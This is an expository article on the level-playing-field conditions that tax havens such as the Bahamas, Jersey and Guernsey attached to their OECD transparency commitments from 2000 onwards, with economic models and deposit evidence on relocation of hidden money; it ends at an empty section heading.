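# The level-playing-field condition in tax havens' transparency commitments

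## The campaign against tax havens and what it asked them to promise

A level-playing-field condition is a clause or stated understanding that a financial centre will keep a promise of tax transparency only if its competitors accept the same duties on the same timetable. Many small centres attached one to the promises they made from 2000 onwards, when the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), at the time a group of 29 mostly rich countries, was pressing them to share information with foreign tax authorities. Governments in the Caribbean, the Pacific and the Channel Islands agreed to share it provided that Switzerland, Luxembourg and other rivals did the same. The OECD's *Harmful Tax Competition* (1998), the report that began the campaign, had already used "level playing field" to mean a world in which investors choose where to put their money for economic reasons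 and not mainly to save tax.

### Secrecy and the exchange of information

Most rich countries tax their residents on income from anywhere in the world. A tax authority can check a return against the records of domestic banks and employers, but it has no such power abroad. If foreign law forbids banks to disclose their clients' affairs, the authority has to rely on what the taxpayer declares. The foreign government may be unable to help, because in some jurisdictions, as the OECD pointed out in 1998, the local tax administration cannot compel banks to hand over information either. Where the jurisdiction also charges little or no tax, undeclared income escapes tax almost entirely.

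Shell companies add another layer of secrecy. Senator Carl Levin described the usual arrangement at a hearing he chaired, recorded in the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *What Is the U.S. Position on Offshore Tax Havens?* (2001). A lawyer or trust company in the haven sets up a company under a law that hides its owner. The company opens an account at a local bank, which usually keeps the money in its own account at a larger bank in the United States or another big financial centre, so the money may stay close to the owner's home even though the owner's name is kept offshore.

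Levin put the American tax loss at $70 billion a year, but Treasury Secretary Paul O'Neill told the U.S. Senate that nobody could measure it precisely, since evaders do not report themselves and the evidence is anecdotal. The best of this evidence came from John Mathewson, the former owner of a Cayman Islands bank with about 2,000 accounts, who testified that 95% of his clients were American citizens and that virtually all of them were evading tax. O'Neill also conceded, under questioning, that the United States had "a secrecy aspect" of its own. It did not tax the interest that foreign individuals earned there, and he was not sure that it would tell their governments about the money without a treaty.

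Governments can obtain information that tax havens keep secret in two ways. Suppose a dentist in Lyon keeps undeclared savings in a Jersey bank. Under exchange on request, the French tax authority must first suspect her. It then writes to the Jersey authority, naming her and explaining why the information is relevant to a tax inquiry, and Jersey obtains the bank's records and sends them. Under automatic exchange, the bank identifies her as a French tax resident and reports her account to the Jersey authority, which sends France data every year on all French residents with accounts in Jersey. The French authority can compare the figures with her tax return even if it had no reason to suspect her.

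In 2000 the OECD asked the havens only for exchange on request. The OECD and the G20 group of large economies produced a worldwide standard for automatic exchange, the Common Reporting Standard (CRS), in 2014. According to the OECD's *Peer Review of the Automatic Exchange of Financial Account Information 2025 Update* (2025), 116 jurisdictions have begun automatic exchange, and in 2024 they sent one another data on over 171 million accounts worth nearly €13 trillion, including, in some cases, accounts that a taxpayer holds through a company. Exchange on request is still in use, with 139 jurisdictions reporting that they used it in 2024, according to the OECD's *International community meets in New Delhi to reflect on latest advances* (2025).

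### The 1998 report and two abstentions

Ministers of the OECD countries asked for the 1998 report in 1996, and the leaders of the G7, seven large rich economies, backed the request at their summit in Lyon. The report, drafted under French and Japanese chairmanship, covered only finance and other services that a company can move across a border more or less on paper, and left factories for later. It accepted that countries should remain free to design their own tax systems, and it did not object to low tax rates as such. It argued that the harm came when a country tailored its rules to draw in savings and profits that had arisen elsewhere.

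The OECD identified a tax haven by four criteria:

- no tax, or only nominal tax, on the relevant income;
- laws or administrative practices that prevent the effective exchange of information with other governments;
- a lack of transparency in the way its laws and administration operate;
- no requirement that a business carry on substantial activity there, so that companies can book profits in a place where they do hardly any work.

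This test considered the tax rate first. It ruled out countries with ordinary income taxes, but did not automatically treat a country with none as a haven. However, the OECD added that zero tax might be enough if the place also offered itself, or if people merely saw it, as somewhere for foreigners to escape tax at home. Senator Susan Collins said at the 2001 hearing that after reading this she could see why critics saw the project as a campaign against low taxes.

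The OECD had a separate category, the harmful preferential tax regime, for countries that do raise serious revenue from income tax, including its own members. Such a regime was a set of special rules for mobile business inside an otherwise normal tax system, often closed to local taxpayers. The OECD reasoned that a country without income tax loses nothing in a race to the bottom and so was unlikely to help stop one, whereas a country with revenue at stake would more readily agree to act. Members would therefore draw up a list of tax havens outside the organisation, while they themselves got guidelines, a review that began with each country examining its own rules, and five years to remove the harmful features. The reasoning is sensible up to a point, but it fits poorly with a country that taxes its own residents properly and sells secrecy to other countries' residents.

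The seventh of the report's 19 recommendations called on countries to review their laws on bank information to remove obstacles for tax authorities. Two OECD members, Luxembourg and Switzerland, abstained when the organization's Council adopted the report on 9 April 1998, and the OECD printed their explanations in an annex. Luxembourg complained that the purpose seemed to be less to counter harmful competition than "to abolish bank secrecy", and it refused to accept limits on information exchange as the criterion for identifying a tax haven. Both governments wanted withholding taxes recognized as an alternative. Under such a tax, the bank deducts a share of the interest and pays it to the state, and the client can remain anonymous.

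Switzerland had seriously considered a veto, which would have stopped the report, but abstained so that the others could go ahead. It predicted in its statement that a selective and repressive approach would give offshore territories no incentive to join in, and might make them more attractive. Luxembourg complained that the report did too little about members with dependencies of their own. Both countries ended their statements by declaring that they would not be bound by the report.

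### The list of June 2000

The OECD then used published sources to identify 47 jurisdictions, asked each for information, and judged them against the criteria in November 1999. Six did not meet the criteria. Another six, Bermuda, the Cayman Islands, Cyprus, Malta, Mauritius and San Marino, promised reform before publication, and the OECD left out their names even if they still met the criteria. It named the remaining 35 in *Towards Global Tax Co-operation* (2000). Panama, Liechtenstein, Monaco and Bahrain were among them, but most were small islands, and eight were British territories or Crown dependencies.

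The same report named 47 preferential regimes inside OECD countries, coincidentally the same as the number of jurisdictions under review. They included Ireland's International Financial Services Centre, Belgium's co-ordination centres and the United States' foreign sales corporations. The OECD called these regimes only "potentially harmful" because it had not yet weighed all the factors, and it promised guidance to help members decide which were actually harmful. The Swiss entries concerned administrative and service companies, and Luxembourg's concerned reinsurers, finance branches and fund managers. None of these entries concerned the secrecy of private bank accounts, and the OECD had already assigned the taxation of interest on foreign deposits to a separate working party in 1998.

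A government could gain a good deal by committing early. Levin noted that the Cayman Islands had flatly rejected tax information exchange for years, and its change of mind surprised him. *Cayman Islands Recognised By The OECD* (2000), by Maples Group, a law firm with a large Cayman practice, reproduces the government's announcement and the firm's letters to clients. Cayman would stay off what the firm called the "blacklist" and keep its zero rate of direct tax. It would answer only specific requests for information, on criminal tax matters from the first tax year after December 2003 and also on civil matters after December 2005. The government also promised to advise the islands' financial firms against aggressive marketing that relied on secrecy.

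The 35 listed jurisdictions had until 31 July 2001 to make a similar promise. Those that did had six months to agree a plan with the OECD, had to take at least one significant step within the first year, and could not introduce new harmful practices in the meantime. The rest would automatically go onto a further list, the List of Uncooperative Tax Havens. When the Isle of Man and the Netherlands Antilles signed up in December 2000, the OECD (2000) announced that their commitments ensured they would not be on that list.

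### What a commitment contained

A centre made its commitment in a letter to the OECD's Secretary-General, with an annex of specifications. The commitment was a political promise, and a foreign tax authority could not use it to obtain bank records. To share them, the centre still needed a legal mechanism, usually an agreement with the country that wanted the information. OECD members and committed jurisdictions drafted a model agreement, the OECD's *Agreement on Exchange of Information in Tax Matters* (2002), in a working group chaired by Malta and the Netherlands.

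A progress report by the OECD (2001) sets out the commitments most clearly. Centres promised that their authorities would have access to the identity of the real owners of companies, trusts and other entities, and to bank information relevant to tax. Businesses would have to draw up proper accounts and either have them audited or file them, with exceptions for very small or purely local businesses. Centres also had to end secret tax rulings and negotiable tax rates. At first the OECD also wanted them to abolish rules that attracted business without substantial activity, but it dropped this demand in 2001.

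The centre then had to pass information to a foreign tax authority on request, where it might be relevant to a specific inquiry. It had to do so in criminal cases even if the conduct was not a crime under its own law, and in civil cases even if it had no interest in the information for its own taxes, as was usually true of a government without an income tax. The civil requirement was the larger concession, because some havens already helped foreign prosecutors with drug cases or criminal tax fraud. The OECD had complained in 1998 that these havens would not open bank records for the ordinary work of detecting avoidance, which it considered just as important for revenue. Everything had to be in place by 31 December 2005.

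Later letters followed the same pattern. Jersey and Guernsey committed in February 2002. In Mondaq's summary (2002), the terms covered ownership, bank information, accounts and exchange of information on specific request, but not automatic exchange. The Cook Islands accepted much the same terms, according to Mondaq's *Cook Islands to Be Removed from OECD List of Tax Havens*.

The OECD backed its request with possible sanctions, which it called defensive measures and which its members might apply together. They could refuse tax deductions for payments to an uncooperative haven, withhold tax on payments to its residents, end tax treaties with it, impose a levy on transactions, or audit more closely anyone who did business there. The OECD also invited governments to take the list into account when they gave non-essential aid. None of this was compulsory, and each country would decide under its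 own law which measures to use and how strictly to apply them.

Even a vague threat mattered to jurisdictions that depended on foreign customers. Offshore banks need accounts at banks in the large centres, as Levin observed, and offshore brokers need access to other countries' markets. The OECD accepted that some jurisdictions might also lose financial business by keeping their promises, and offered to look for ways to help them restructure their economies.

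### Members and non-members

The OECD also gave its own members until April 2003 to remove the harmful features of their preferential regimes, although taxpayers who already benefited could continue to do so until the end of 2005. The main deadline was stricter than the one for the havens, but the sanctions were unequal. The OECD set 31 July 2001 as the date after which co-ordinated measures against the havens could begin. It wrote only that other countries "may wish to take defensive measures" against members whose harmful features outlasted the deadlines. The OECD conceded in 2001 that the difference in timing raised concerns about a level playing field.

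The Council addressed its recommendation of June 2000 to members "having approved the 1998 Report", which left out Luxembourg and Switzerland. In 2001 both reiterated their abstentions, and Belgium and Portugal abstained too. Mondaq's *An Agreement Is Reached with the OECD*, a commentary from 2002, concluded that the OECD needed its own members behind the proposals before it pressed onerous duties on anyone else. Grenada and Vanuatu had no seat in the Council and so could not abstain. They had to sign by the deadline or go on the list, while Luxembourg and Switzerland, which had bank secrecy laws of their own, had stayed out of the project by abstaining.

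## Why a financial centre does not want to open up alone

A client who disliked the new rules in Jersey or Grenada could move their money to Switzerland or Luxembourg, which were outside the OECD's project. A bank deposit can cross a border in a day, and someone who pays for secrecy has little reason to stay once a centre stops providing it. The centre then loses fees, jobs and government revenue. The client's home country collects no more tax, because the money is now hidden somewhere else.

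*The End of Bank Secrecy?* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) begins with an example. In August 2009, France and Switzerland agreed to exchange bank information on request. Over the following months, one of France's richest people and her wealth manager were taped discussing two undeclared Swiss accounts worth $160 million. The manager thought it too risky to leave the money in Switzerland or bring it back to France, and suggested moving it to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had agreed to exchange information with France. The money returned to France only after the tapes became public.

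The governments behind the campaign accepted that this was a problem. In 2004 the G20 said that countries meeting the standards needed confidence that they would not be at a disadvantage and that centres refusing the standards would not benefit. The OECD's *Tax Co-operation 2006* explained the level playing field as a way to ensure that activities "do not simply migrate" to countries that withhold information. *A Level Playing Field and the Space for Small States* describes the OECD's targets as mostly small states with few other routes to economic development, which makes the loss of business harder to bear.

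### Six centres and a seventh

An example with invented figures shows how the incentive changes as centres give up secrecy. Six centres share 120 units of secrecy income equally, so each earns 20. Clients move freely to whichever centres still offer secrecy, and the total never shrinks. Foreign governments threaten to penalise any centre that stays secret, and a centre gives up secrecy once the penalty equals the income it would lose.

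The first centre leaves for a penalty of 20. Its clients spread themselves over the other five, which now earn 24 each, so the second centre needs a penalty of 24. The last one holds all the business and will not leave for less than 120. Now add a seventh centre that no penalty can reach:

| Centre to leave | Penalty needed, six centres | Penalty needed, with a seventh out of reach |
|---|---|---|
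| First | 20 | 17.1 |
| Second | 24 | 20 |
| Third | 30 | 24 |
| Fourth | 40 | 30 |
| Fifth | 60 | 40 |
| Sixth | 120 | 60 |
| Secrecy income that remains | 0 | 120 |

The seventh centre makes it easier to get the other six to open, because it takes a share of the business throughout. But once they do, it has all 120 units, and there is as much evasion as at the start. If each of the six promises to open provided the other five do, all six can open. A promise that also depends on the seventh opening will never take effect, because the seventh stays closed.

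On these figures, a centre that opens up loses 20 whether or not its rivals do the same, so it is not obvious why it should insist that they do. One possible reason is greed, since the income of a centre that stays secret rises to 24, then 30, then 40 as its rivals open up. A more respectable reason, which the example leaves out, is that some clients would prefer secrecy but would keep their money in a centre without it, for the sake of its courts or lawyers, if no rival offered secrecy. A centre that opens alone loses these clients too, but it can keep them if its rivals open at the same time.

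### The price of closing the last haven

In *Fighting Multiple Tax Havens* (2010, published in a journal in 2012), Elsayyad and Konrad model the rising price formally. Their model has one high-tax country and two havens. The country first offers the havens money to close, then sets its tax rate. Any haven still open chooses a fee, which cannot exceed the tax the client saves. Some of the country's capital never leaves. Some is tied to one haven or the other, perhaps because of language or distance, and the rest goes wherever the fee is lowest.

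Let h₁ and h₂ be the shares of capital loyal to the larger and the smaller haven, m the share that moves freely, and r the highest possible tax rate. A haven can always charge the full rate and serve only its loyal clients, which guarantees it a minimum income. When both havens are operating, the larger earns h₁r and the smaller earns (h₂ + m)r × h₁/(h₁ + m). If one closes, the other has no competitor and can charge mobile clients the full rate too, so its income rises to (h + m)r, where h is its own loyal share.

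Suppose that taxing all the capital at the top rate would raise 100. Of the capital, 70% never moves, 10% moves only to the larger haven, 5% moves only to the smaller and 15% moves to either. The larger haven then earns 10 and the smaller earns 8. The country can approach them one at a time or make a joint offer that lapses unless both accept.

| Offer | Larger haven receives | Smaller haven receives | Total cost |
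|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Larger haven first | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Smaller haven first | 25 | 8 | 33 |

If a unit of public revenue is worth 1.5 units of private income to the country, the country should pay no more than 22 to close both havens. Only the joint offer is therefore worth making. Elsayyad and Konrad prove this generally for a country that values revenue enough to keep its taxes high. They also show that closing one haven is worse for the country than closing neither, because the compensation uses up at least all the extra tax and residents who still hide money abroad pay higher fees to the remaining haven.

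A country that must negotiate with havens one at a time should start with the one that has the most loyal clients. In practice, governments did roughly the reverse. Elsayyad and Konrad observe that recent agreements had mostly involved smaller havens, and that OECD countries and financial centres had signed only 100 agreements between 2000 and April 2009.

The model supports linked commitments because they save the high-tax country money by removing any haven's hope of being the last one left. In the example, the larger haven receives 10 whether the country makes a joint offer or approaches it first. The smaller one receives 8 under the joint offer, instead of the 20 it could have extracted by holding out. This argument has little to do with fairness to havens. On this reasoning, the OECD had more to gain from a level-playing-field condition than the centres that asked for one.

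The OECD threatened penalties and did not offer payments. Elsayyad and Konrad use payments mainly for simplicity, and point out that punishment also harms the country that inflicts it. The larger difficulty is that a joint offer can fail even when both havens would gain by accepting. If each expects the other to refuse, it loses nothing by refusing too, and both can keep their secrecy indefinitely. Elsayyad and Konrad propose a small payment to a haven that accepts when the other does not, which gives each a reason to accept whatever it expects the other to do.

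### Clients who have to guess

*Coordination and the fight against tax havens* (Konrad and Stolper, 2016) drops the assumption made so far that clients trust every haven to keep their secrets. Its main model has a single haven and many small investors. The investors first decide whether to hide their money there. The haven then decides, perhaps years later, whether to keep its secrecy laws under foreign pressure.

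An investor who keeps money at home pays tax t. An investor who hides it in a haven pays only a fee s if the haven stays secret, but bears a larger cost d, including fines, if the haven opens. The haven earns the fees minus a running cost c per unit of capital, and bears a fixed cost from foreign pressure such as sanctions or blacklisting. It therefore stays secret only if it has attracted enough investors to cover that fixed cost.

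Over a wide range of pressure this leads to two possible outcomes, much as in a bank run. If investors expect the haven to hold out, they bring their money, and the income makes holding out worthwhile. If they expect it to give in, they stay away and it has nothing left to defend. Konrad and Stolper then assume that each investor has a slightly inaccurate estimate of the pressure on the haven. This small change leaves only one outcome. When the inaccuracy is very small, the haven stays secret as long as the fixed cost is no greater than

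(s − c) × (t − s) / (d − s).

Suppose again that the tax is 10, the fee is 2, the detection cost is 18 and there is no running cost. If all the investors came, the haven would earn 2 and could in principle withstand pressure of up to 2, but it gives in above 1 because investors do not trust it to resist more than that. With a fee of 6, it could withstand pressure of 2. With a fee of 9, the figure falls back to 1 because clients would save too little to justify the risk. In this model, higher taxes abroad and amnesties that let evaders confess cheaply strengthen the haven, while heavier fines weaken it.

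When several havens compete, money gathers in those that clients expect to remain havens. *Buckling under pressure* (Konrad and Stolper, 2016), a shorter account for general readers, uses the earlier model of two havens to explain why the last few are the hardest to close. Each time a haven closes, the remaining ones can earn more, so the OECD and the G20 may become "victims of their own success".

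The model also suggests that a centre may start losing clients when it promises to open up, before it has answered a single request. Konrad and Stolper report that investors often took money out of Switzerland just before new measures took effect or governments finally decided on them. If a centre promises unconditionally to open up by a set date, its clients know when to leave. Making the promise conditional on competitors doing the same may persuade some clients to wait, because they can expect secrecy to last at least until the competitors give it up too.

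But clients cannot always escape by moving. Switzerland allowed the bank UBS to give the American authorities information on 4,450 clients, covering 2001 to 2008. UBS would still have had those records if a client had moved to Singapore in 2009. A centre therefore fears relocation most when it opens only its future records and announces the change well ahead. The Cayman Islands did this in 2000, when they promised information only for tax years that were more than three years away.

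### What depositors did after 2009

The premise that clients move can be tested because in April 2009 the G20 threatened sanctions against havens that had not signed at least 12 information-exchange treaties. Havens signed more than 300 by the end of that year. Johannesen and Zucman obtained confidential quarterly data from the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, on the deposits that residents of each country held in each of 13 havens from the end of 2003 to the middle of 2011. The data exclude deposits that banks hold with one another.

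The design compares pairs of places. French deposits in Jersey form one pair, German deposits in Luxembourg another. For each pair the study asks whether deposits fell after a treaty, relative to pairs that had none:

log(deposits) = constant + β × (treaty signed) + pair effect + quarter effect + error.

The pair effect controls for anything fixed about a pair, such as distance or a common language, and the quarter effect controls for shocks common to all pairs, such as the financial crisis. With 1,285 pairs of a haven and an ordinary country, the estimate of β is −0.116, which means deposits fell by about 11%. Most of the fall came at least two quarters after signature. Johannesen and Zucman reckon that evaders own around half of the deposits and companies own much of the rest. If so, evaders' own deposits fell by about 22%.

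To find out where the money went, they counted, for each haven, how many treaties a saver's country had signed with other havens. Each additional treaty raised deposits by that country's residents by about 1.2% in havens that had no treaty with it, and had no such effect in havens that did. The rise was 1.8% in havens that also stayed out of the European Union's Savings Directive, under which participating havens taxed the interest of EU residents. OECD countries signed six treaties with havens on average, which implies a rise of roughly 7% in each haven without one.

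Total deposits in the havens that report to the bank stayed at around $2.7 trillion from 2007 to 2011, but their distribution among havens changed. Jersey lost the equivalent of 4% of all haven deposits, or about $100 billion, and Hong Kong gained 2.5%, or about $65 billion. Guernsey signed 19 treaties that met the OECD's standard and its deposits fell by 15%, while Cyprus signed two and its deposits grew by 60%, though its figures start only in late 2008. The treaties may not explain all of these changes, but the changes fit the detailed estimates well.

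Johannesen and Zucman checked whether havens had simply signed with countries whose residents were already withdrawing money, and found no sign of it. Treaties also had no effect on deposits between banks, which evaders do not use, so a general decline in the centres that signed is unlikely to explain the fall. The evidence for relocation is somewhat weaker than the evidence for the fall. It disappears when the regressions allow for separate yearly shocks in each haven and each saver's country. The regressions also leave out Hong Kong and Singapore, for which separate bilateral data were not available, and the data cover only deposits, although three-quarters of what foreigners keep in Switzerland is in shares and bonds.

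So the centres were right that some clients would move to less cooperative rivals, but most of the evaders' money seems to have stayed where it was, unlike in the example of the six. That may be because exchange on request was not much of a threat. The United States made only 894 requests in five years under more than 80 treaties, while a single Swiss bank admitted to having over 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts. A stricter duty to exchange information could well drive more clients out.

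Evaders can also stay in the same haven and hide their money in a new way. In *Tax Evasion in New Disguise?* (2017, updated 2019), Menkhoff and Miethe followed 1,397 pairs of countries up to the end of 2017. They estimated a larger initial fall of 27.5%, but it faded with time, and treaties signed after 2010 had no further effect. Relocation alone could not explain this pattern, and they found no evidence that owners had begun to declare their money. A centre that gave up secrecy may therefore have kept or regained some clients who had found a new way to hide.

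### Fairness or delay

Critics doubt that the centres ever meant to open up. In 2015 Luxembourg's finance minister, Pierre Gramegna, said that his country was committed to international reforms of corporate tax as long as they created a level playing field. The Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, replied that such statements tend to mean "we won't do this until everyone else does this". The group argued that this can usually be shortened to "We won't do this", because the others never all sign up. It admitted that it could not know what Gramegna had in mind, and thought that reform in Luxembourg might be getting easier.

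When told that relocation is only an excuse, a centre can fairly reply that the deposits of Guernsey and Cyprus prove it has good reason to wait. But the deposit figures do not show whether Guernsey or its rivals would have opened on equal terms. Johannesen and Zucman recommend a comprehensive agreement that leaves evaders no haven to move to, and do not treat their findings as a case for patience. Tax Research UK's *The OECD's tax haven initiative has, so far, failed*, a campaigner's blog post, cited the same results as proof that the world needed automatic exchange.

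As long as one important rival keeps its secrecy, a sincere centre and a stalling one behave in the same way, but the wording of the condition offers some evidence of which is which. A sincere centre can name the rivals it means and accept a date and an outside judge of whether they have complied. A centre that demands compliance from every financial centre in the world, and reserves the right to decide when they have complied, can postpone its own duty forever.

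A centre's choice of comparison group is hard to judge. If it names a rival that no penalty can reach, it will never have to keep its promise, but that rival may be where its clients would go. Deposit data can help. If money leaving Jersey turns up in Hong Kong, Jersey has an honest reason to name Hong Kong, even though this makes the condition much harder to meet. It has no such reason to name a centre that does not compete for its clients.

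A centre's preparations are probably a better sign of whether it intends to open than the wording of its commitment. A centre that intends to open can pass the necessary laws and give its tax authority access to bank records while it waits, so that it can begin exchanging information as soon as its rivals do. A centre that is only stalling has less reason to prepare, because it would be paying for systems it hopes never to use. A centre that intends to open should also be willing to make its conditional promise legally binding, since it would owe nothing until the others joined.

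In 2009, pressure reached all the havens at once, and within five days every one of them had promised to sign 12 treaties. They may have been waiting for one another, but they may also have been waiting for a serious threat. But almost a third of the treaties havens signed that year were with other havens, and these did nothing to help France or Germany find hidden accounts. Johannesen and Zucman conclude that some havens very likely wanted to reach 12 without conceding much.

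## The conditions in the Caribbean, Pacific and Channel Islands letters

The Bahamas attached six conditions to the commitment it sent the OECD in March 2002. It described the rivals that would have to accept the same duties and set dates for its own, but it did not say who would decide whether the rivals had complied. Twenty centres made commitments between February and April of that year. Several others also included a level-playing-field condition, but with different comparison groups and different ways to get out of the commitment.

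### How the Bahamas arrived at its wording

The OECD had by then moved its deadline from July 2001 to 28 February 2002, according to *OECD report on tax havens released* (2001), from New Zealand's Inland Revenue. Three days before the new deadline, Wendy Warren's *OECD Initiative* (2002) set out what the Bahamian financial industry wanted. Warren ran the Bahamas Financial Services Board, which the industry and the government had set up to promote the islands as a financial centre. She wrote that the OECD was "now accepting" references to a level playing field in commitments but had not made clear whom they covered or when they applied.

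Warren wanted them to cover every OECD member and every other centre that sold financial services across borders, in particular Hong Kong and Singapore, which the OECD had not listed. She also wanted everyone to move at the same time. She argued that it would be unreasonable to ask a small nation to change its laws before Delaware, Switzerland and Singapore had "agreed and implemented similar changes". The OECD was asking committed jurisdictions for a 12-month plan of action, and the 12 months would end before its own members had to act on transparency or information exchange.

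The Bahamian government kept negotiating after the deadline. In his *Statement On The Agreement Of A Commitment* (2002), the finance minister, Sir William Allen, said that the OECD accepted the Bahamian wording on 15 March after months of intense negotiations, and that he submitted the commitment two days later. He gave the usual reason for the condition, that business would otherwise move to rivals, and described the commitment as a framework for treaty negotiations, which could take place provided that competitors had taken on equivalent obligations.

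Prime Minister Hubert Ingraham described the condition a little differently in the Bahamas Financial Services Board's *The Bahamas Reaches An Agreement With The OECD* (2002). He said that no obligation on the Bahamas could be heavier than the corresponding obligations of all its competitors, including OECD members. On Allen's account, the Bahamas owes nothing until its rivals have signed up, whereas Ingraham's version limits its obligations to those of whichever competitor has agreed to least. The two versions had the same effect as long as Switzerland had agreed to nothing. They would have differed if Switzerland had accepted a weaker duty, such as exchange in criminal cases only, because the Bahamas could then have claimed the same terms under Ingraham's version.

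### The six conditions

Alfred Sears, the attorney general in the government that followed Ingraham's, went through the terms at a seminar in May 2003. The Bahamas Financial Services Board's *Bahamas Monitoring Level Playing Field Conditions* (2003) reports his list:

1. The Bahamas would not appear on any list of uncooperative tax havens, and OECD countries would not apply co-ordinated defensive measures to it.
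2. It would protect its economic interests and fiscal autonomy in all negotiations. A level playing field among all OECD members, and those non-members "materially in competition" with it in cross-border financial services, was critical to those interests.
3. OECD countries would impose co-ordinated defensive measures on non-compliant members and non-members alike.
4. The Bahamas would become a full and equal participant in the Global Forum, where OECD members and committed jurisdictions discussed the standards.
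5. The Bahamian Parliament would first have to approve the details of anything that existing law did not provide for.
6. The Bahamas would exchange information on savings for civil tax purposes only once international standards existed in that area.

Provided these conditions were met, the Bahamas would negotiate on the exchange of information in criminal tax matters by 1 January 2004 and in civil matters by 1 January 2006. It attached the same conditions to its promise to make companies keep financial records.

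The OECD could satisfy the first condition immediately by leaving the Bahamas off its list, and it did so in April 2002. The Bahamas received its main benefit more than a year and a half before the first date in its commitment. The condition also weakened the OECD's main means of pressure, because if the OECD later listed the Bahamas for delaying, the Bahamas could answer that the listing had released it from the commitment.

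The second condition sets the comparison group but doesn't define it clearly. Sears applied the test of material competition only to non-members, so all 30 OECD countries had to comply, including Poland and Turkey, which hardly competed with Nassau for offshore clients. Allen's sentence can also be read to cover only the OECD members that did compete. Switzerland is in the group on either reading. Hong Kong and Singapore presumably are too, since Warren had called them principal competitors three weeks earlier, but neither minister named them or explained how much competition was material.

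Warren, Allen and Sears also differed on what rivals had to do. Warren had asked that they implement the changes. Allen required only that they had "assumed obligations", which a signed letter from the Swiss government might have satisfied. Sears expected them to have made commitments with the same scope and time frame by the time the Bahamas had to act. The government therefore seems to have settled for less than its industry wanted. Under the ministers' wording, a rival's promise could trigger the Bahamas' duty to act even if the rival later broke it.

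The third condition was clearly aimed at Switzerland and Luxembourg, which had never accepted the 1998 report. In the version that the Bahamas Financial Services Board published in March 2002, sanctions would apply to any competitor that failed to make an equivalent commitment or to meet the report's standards. But the OECD could not impose sanctions itself, because each member decided whether to do so. It had promised that no centre would face sanctions before an uncooperative OECD member did, and it could keep that promise by sanctioning nobody. To meet the third condition, it had to get its members to sanction Switzerland.

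A seat in the Global Forum was easier to give. It mattered to the Bahamas because the standards were still unfinished, and whoever wrote them would decide how much the Bahamas had to do. The working group that drafted the 2002 model agreement had included 11 committed jurisdictions, among them Bermuda, the Cayman Islands and the Isle of Man, but not the Bahamas. Some of the later signatories did not accept the model as an international standard because they had not helped draft it.

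Sears reported that the Bahamas had attended the October 2002 Global Forum meeting, the only one held since its letter, and had joined a technical group on the records that trusts and partnerships should keep. The meeting agreed that the rules on accounts would remain "a work in progress" until the member governments had agreed on every aspect. Taking part therefore gave a government some power to delay a rule as well as to shape it. An official from an OECD country, interviewed for Rawlings's *Responsive regulation, multilateralism, bilateral tax treaties and the continuing appeal* (2005), saw another benefit in that once a year, governments of places that few people could find on a map sat down with the largest economies and could influence what they decided.

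The last two conditions did not depend on the OECD keeping a promise. Parliamentary approval is an ordinary requirement in a democracy, so the OECD could hardly object to it. But it meant that the Bahamas could fall short of its commitment if its legislators voted no, even if every competitor complied.

The savings condition may have excluded much of the information foreign tax authorities wanted. Most were interested in undeclared deposits and the interest on them, and a routine inquiry into deposits is a civil matter. If the dentist in Lyon had kept her savings in Nassau, France might have had to wait for the international standard even after January 2006, unless it could treat her case as criminal. Sears connected this condition with the European Union's talks on taxing savings income, which involved Belgium, Luxembourg and Austria inside the Union and the United States, Switzerland, Liechtenstein,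 Monaco, Andorra and San Marino outside it. In effect the Bahamas had a separate comparison group for savings, and Switzerland and Luxembourg were in this group too.

### Who would decide, and what the Bahamas did meanwhile

None of the six conditions, as Sears listed them, provides for an arbitrator or a vote of the Global Forum. He told the seminar that the Bahamas "continues to monitor developments" and remained mindful of its conditions, so in practice the government was judging for itself whether they had been met. It was still doing so in 2009, when Ingraham, back in office, declared his government satisfied that "much progress" had been made towards the level playing field (Bahamas Financial Services Board, *Bahamas Reaffirms 2002 Commitment*, 2009).

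The OECD would have had trouble enforcing the commitment in any case. Rawlings points out that the havens signed memoranda of understanding, not treaties, and he doubts that these were enforceable. The Bahamas could not have sued over the conditions either, but it had less need to, because it could decline to negotiate if a condition was not met. If the Bahamas broke its commitment, the OECD had only the list and whatever sanctions its members were willing to apply.

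The conditions did not prevent the Bahamas from agreeing to exchange information when it chose to. In 2002 it signed an information exchange agreement with the United States, although Switzerland and Luxembourg had still accepted nothing. The agreement covered criminal matters from January 2004 and civil matters from January 2006, in both cases only for tax periods that began after those dates. Sears said that other OECD countries could have similar agreements, provided that all the preconditions "have been fully met at the relevant time", but the United States did not have to wait for this. A government that can sign with its most important partner before the playing field is level is treating the condition as optional. The agreement probably weakens the claim that exchanging information before Switzerland did would ruin the industry, although an agreement with one country exposes only that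 country's taxpayers.

### Guernsey, Jersey and the Isle of Man

Guernsey and Jersey signed identical letters, which the OECD announced on 27 February 2002, a day before the deadline. Jersey's negotiators had a reputation for toughness. According to Mondaq (2002), the island's finance industry supported their approach, and the general view was that the Channel Islands had obtained tighter and perhaps more favourable terms than other centres.

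In their letters, the islands stressed the importance of a level playing field, but they only assumed that other jurisdictions, including OECD members, would face the common defensive measures if they failed to adopt equivalent commitments or to satisfy the 1998 standards. The Bahamas used almost the same words less than three weeks later, which suggests that the centres shared drafts or that the OECD offered them all wording it found acceptable. An assumption is weaker than a proviso. If it turns out to be false, the islands have a strong complaint and a reason to reopen the matter, but their duties do not obviously lapse.

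As a second protection, Jersey would negotiate an information exchange agreement only on the basis of full reciprocity, meaning that the other country had the same or equivalent provisions for exchange. It also required safeguards against unauthorised disclosure, and respect for the right to privacy in the European Convention on Human Rights. Reciprocity depends on the country asking for information, unlike a level-playing-field condition, which depends on the countries competing for the same clients. France could meet this requirement by offering to answer Jersey's requests, even if Switzerland still refused to exchange information. A reciprocity clause would have been more awkward for the United States, given O'Neill's doubts about what information it would give foreign governments.

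According to Accountancy Age's *Isle of Man commits to OECD reforms*, the Isle of Man joined the Channel Islands in July 2000 in refusing to reform unless other countries with similar systems had to do the same, and complained that the OECD's list omitted Switzerland and Luxembourg. It committed that December. The OECD welcomed its undertakings on transparency, non-discrimination and effective co-operation, and neither the OECD nor Accountancy Age mentioned any condition on the commitment.

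That silence proves little, because the OECD was equally silent about letters that did contain one. Warren's remark that the OECD was "now accepting" such references is better evidence, because it implies that a centre signing in 2000 would have found it harder to include one. When the first six centres committed in 2000, the OECD said in an announcement, reproduced by the Government of the Cayman Islands, that their letters differed somewhat in form but all represented "a full commitment". So the centres that held out until 2002 may well have got better terms than those that signed first.

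### The Cook Islands and the other letters

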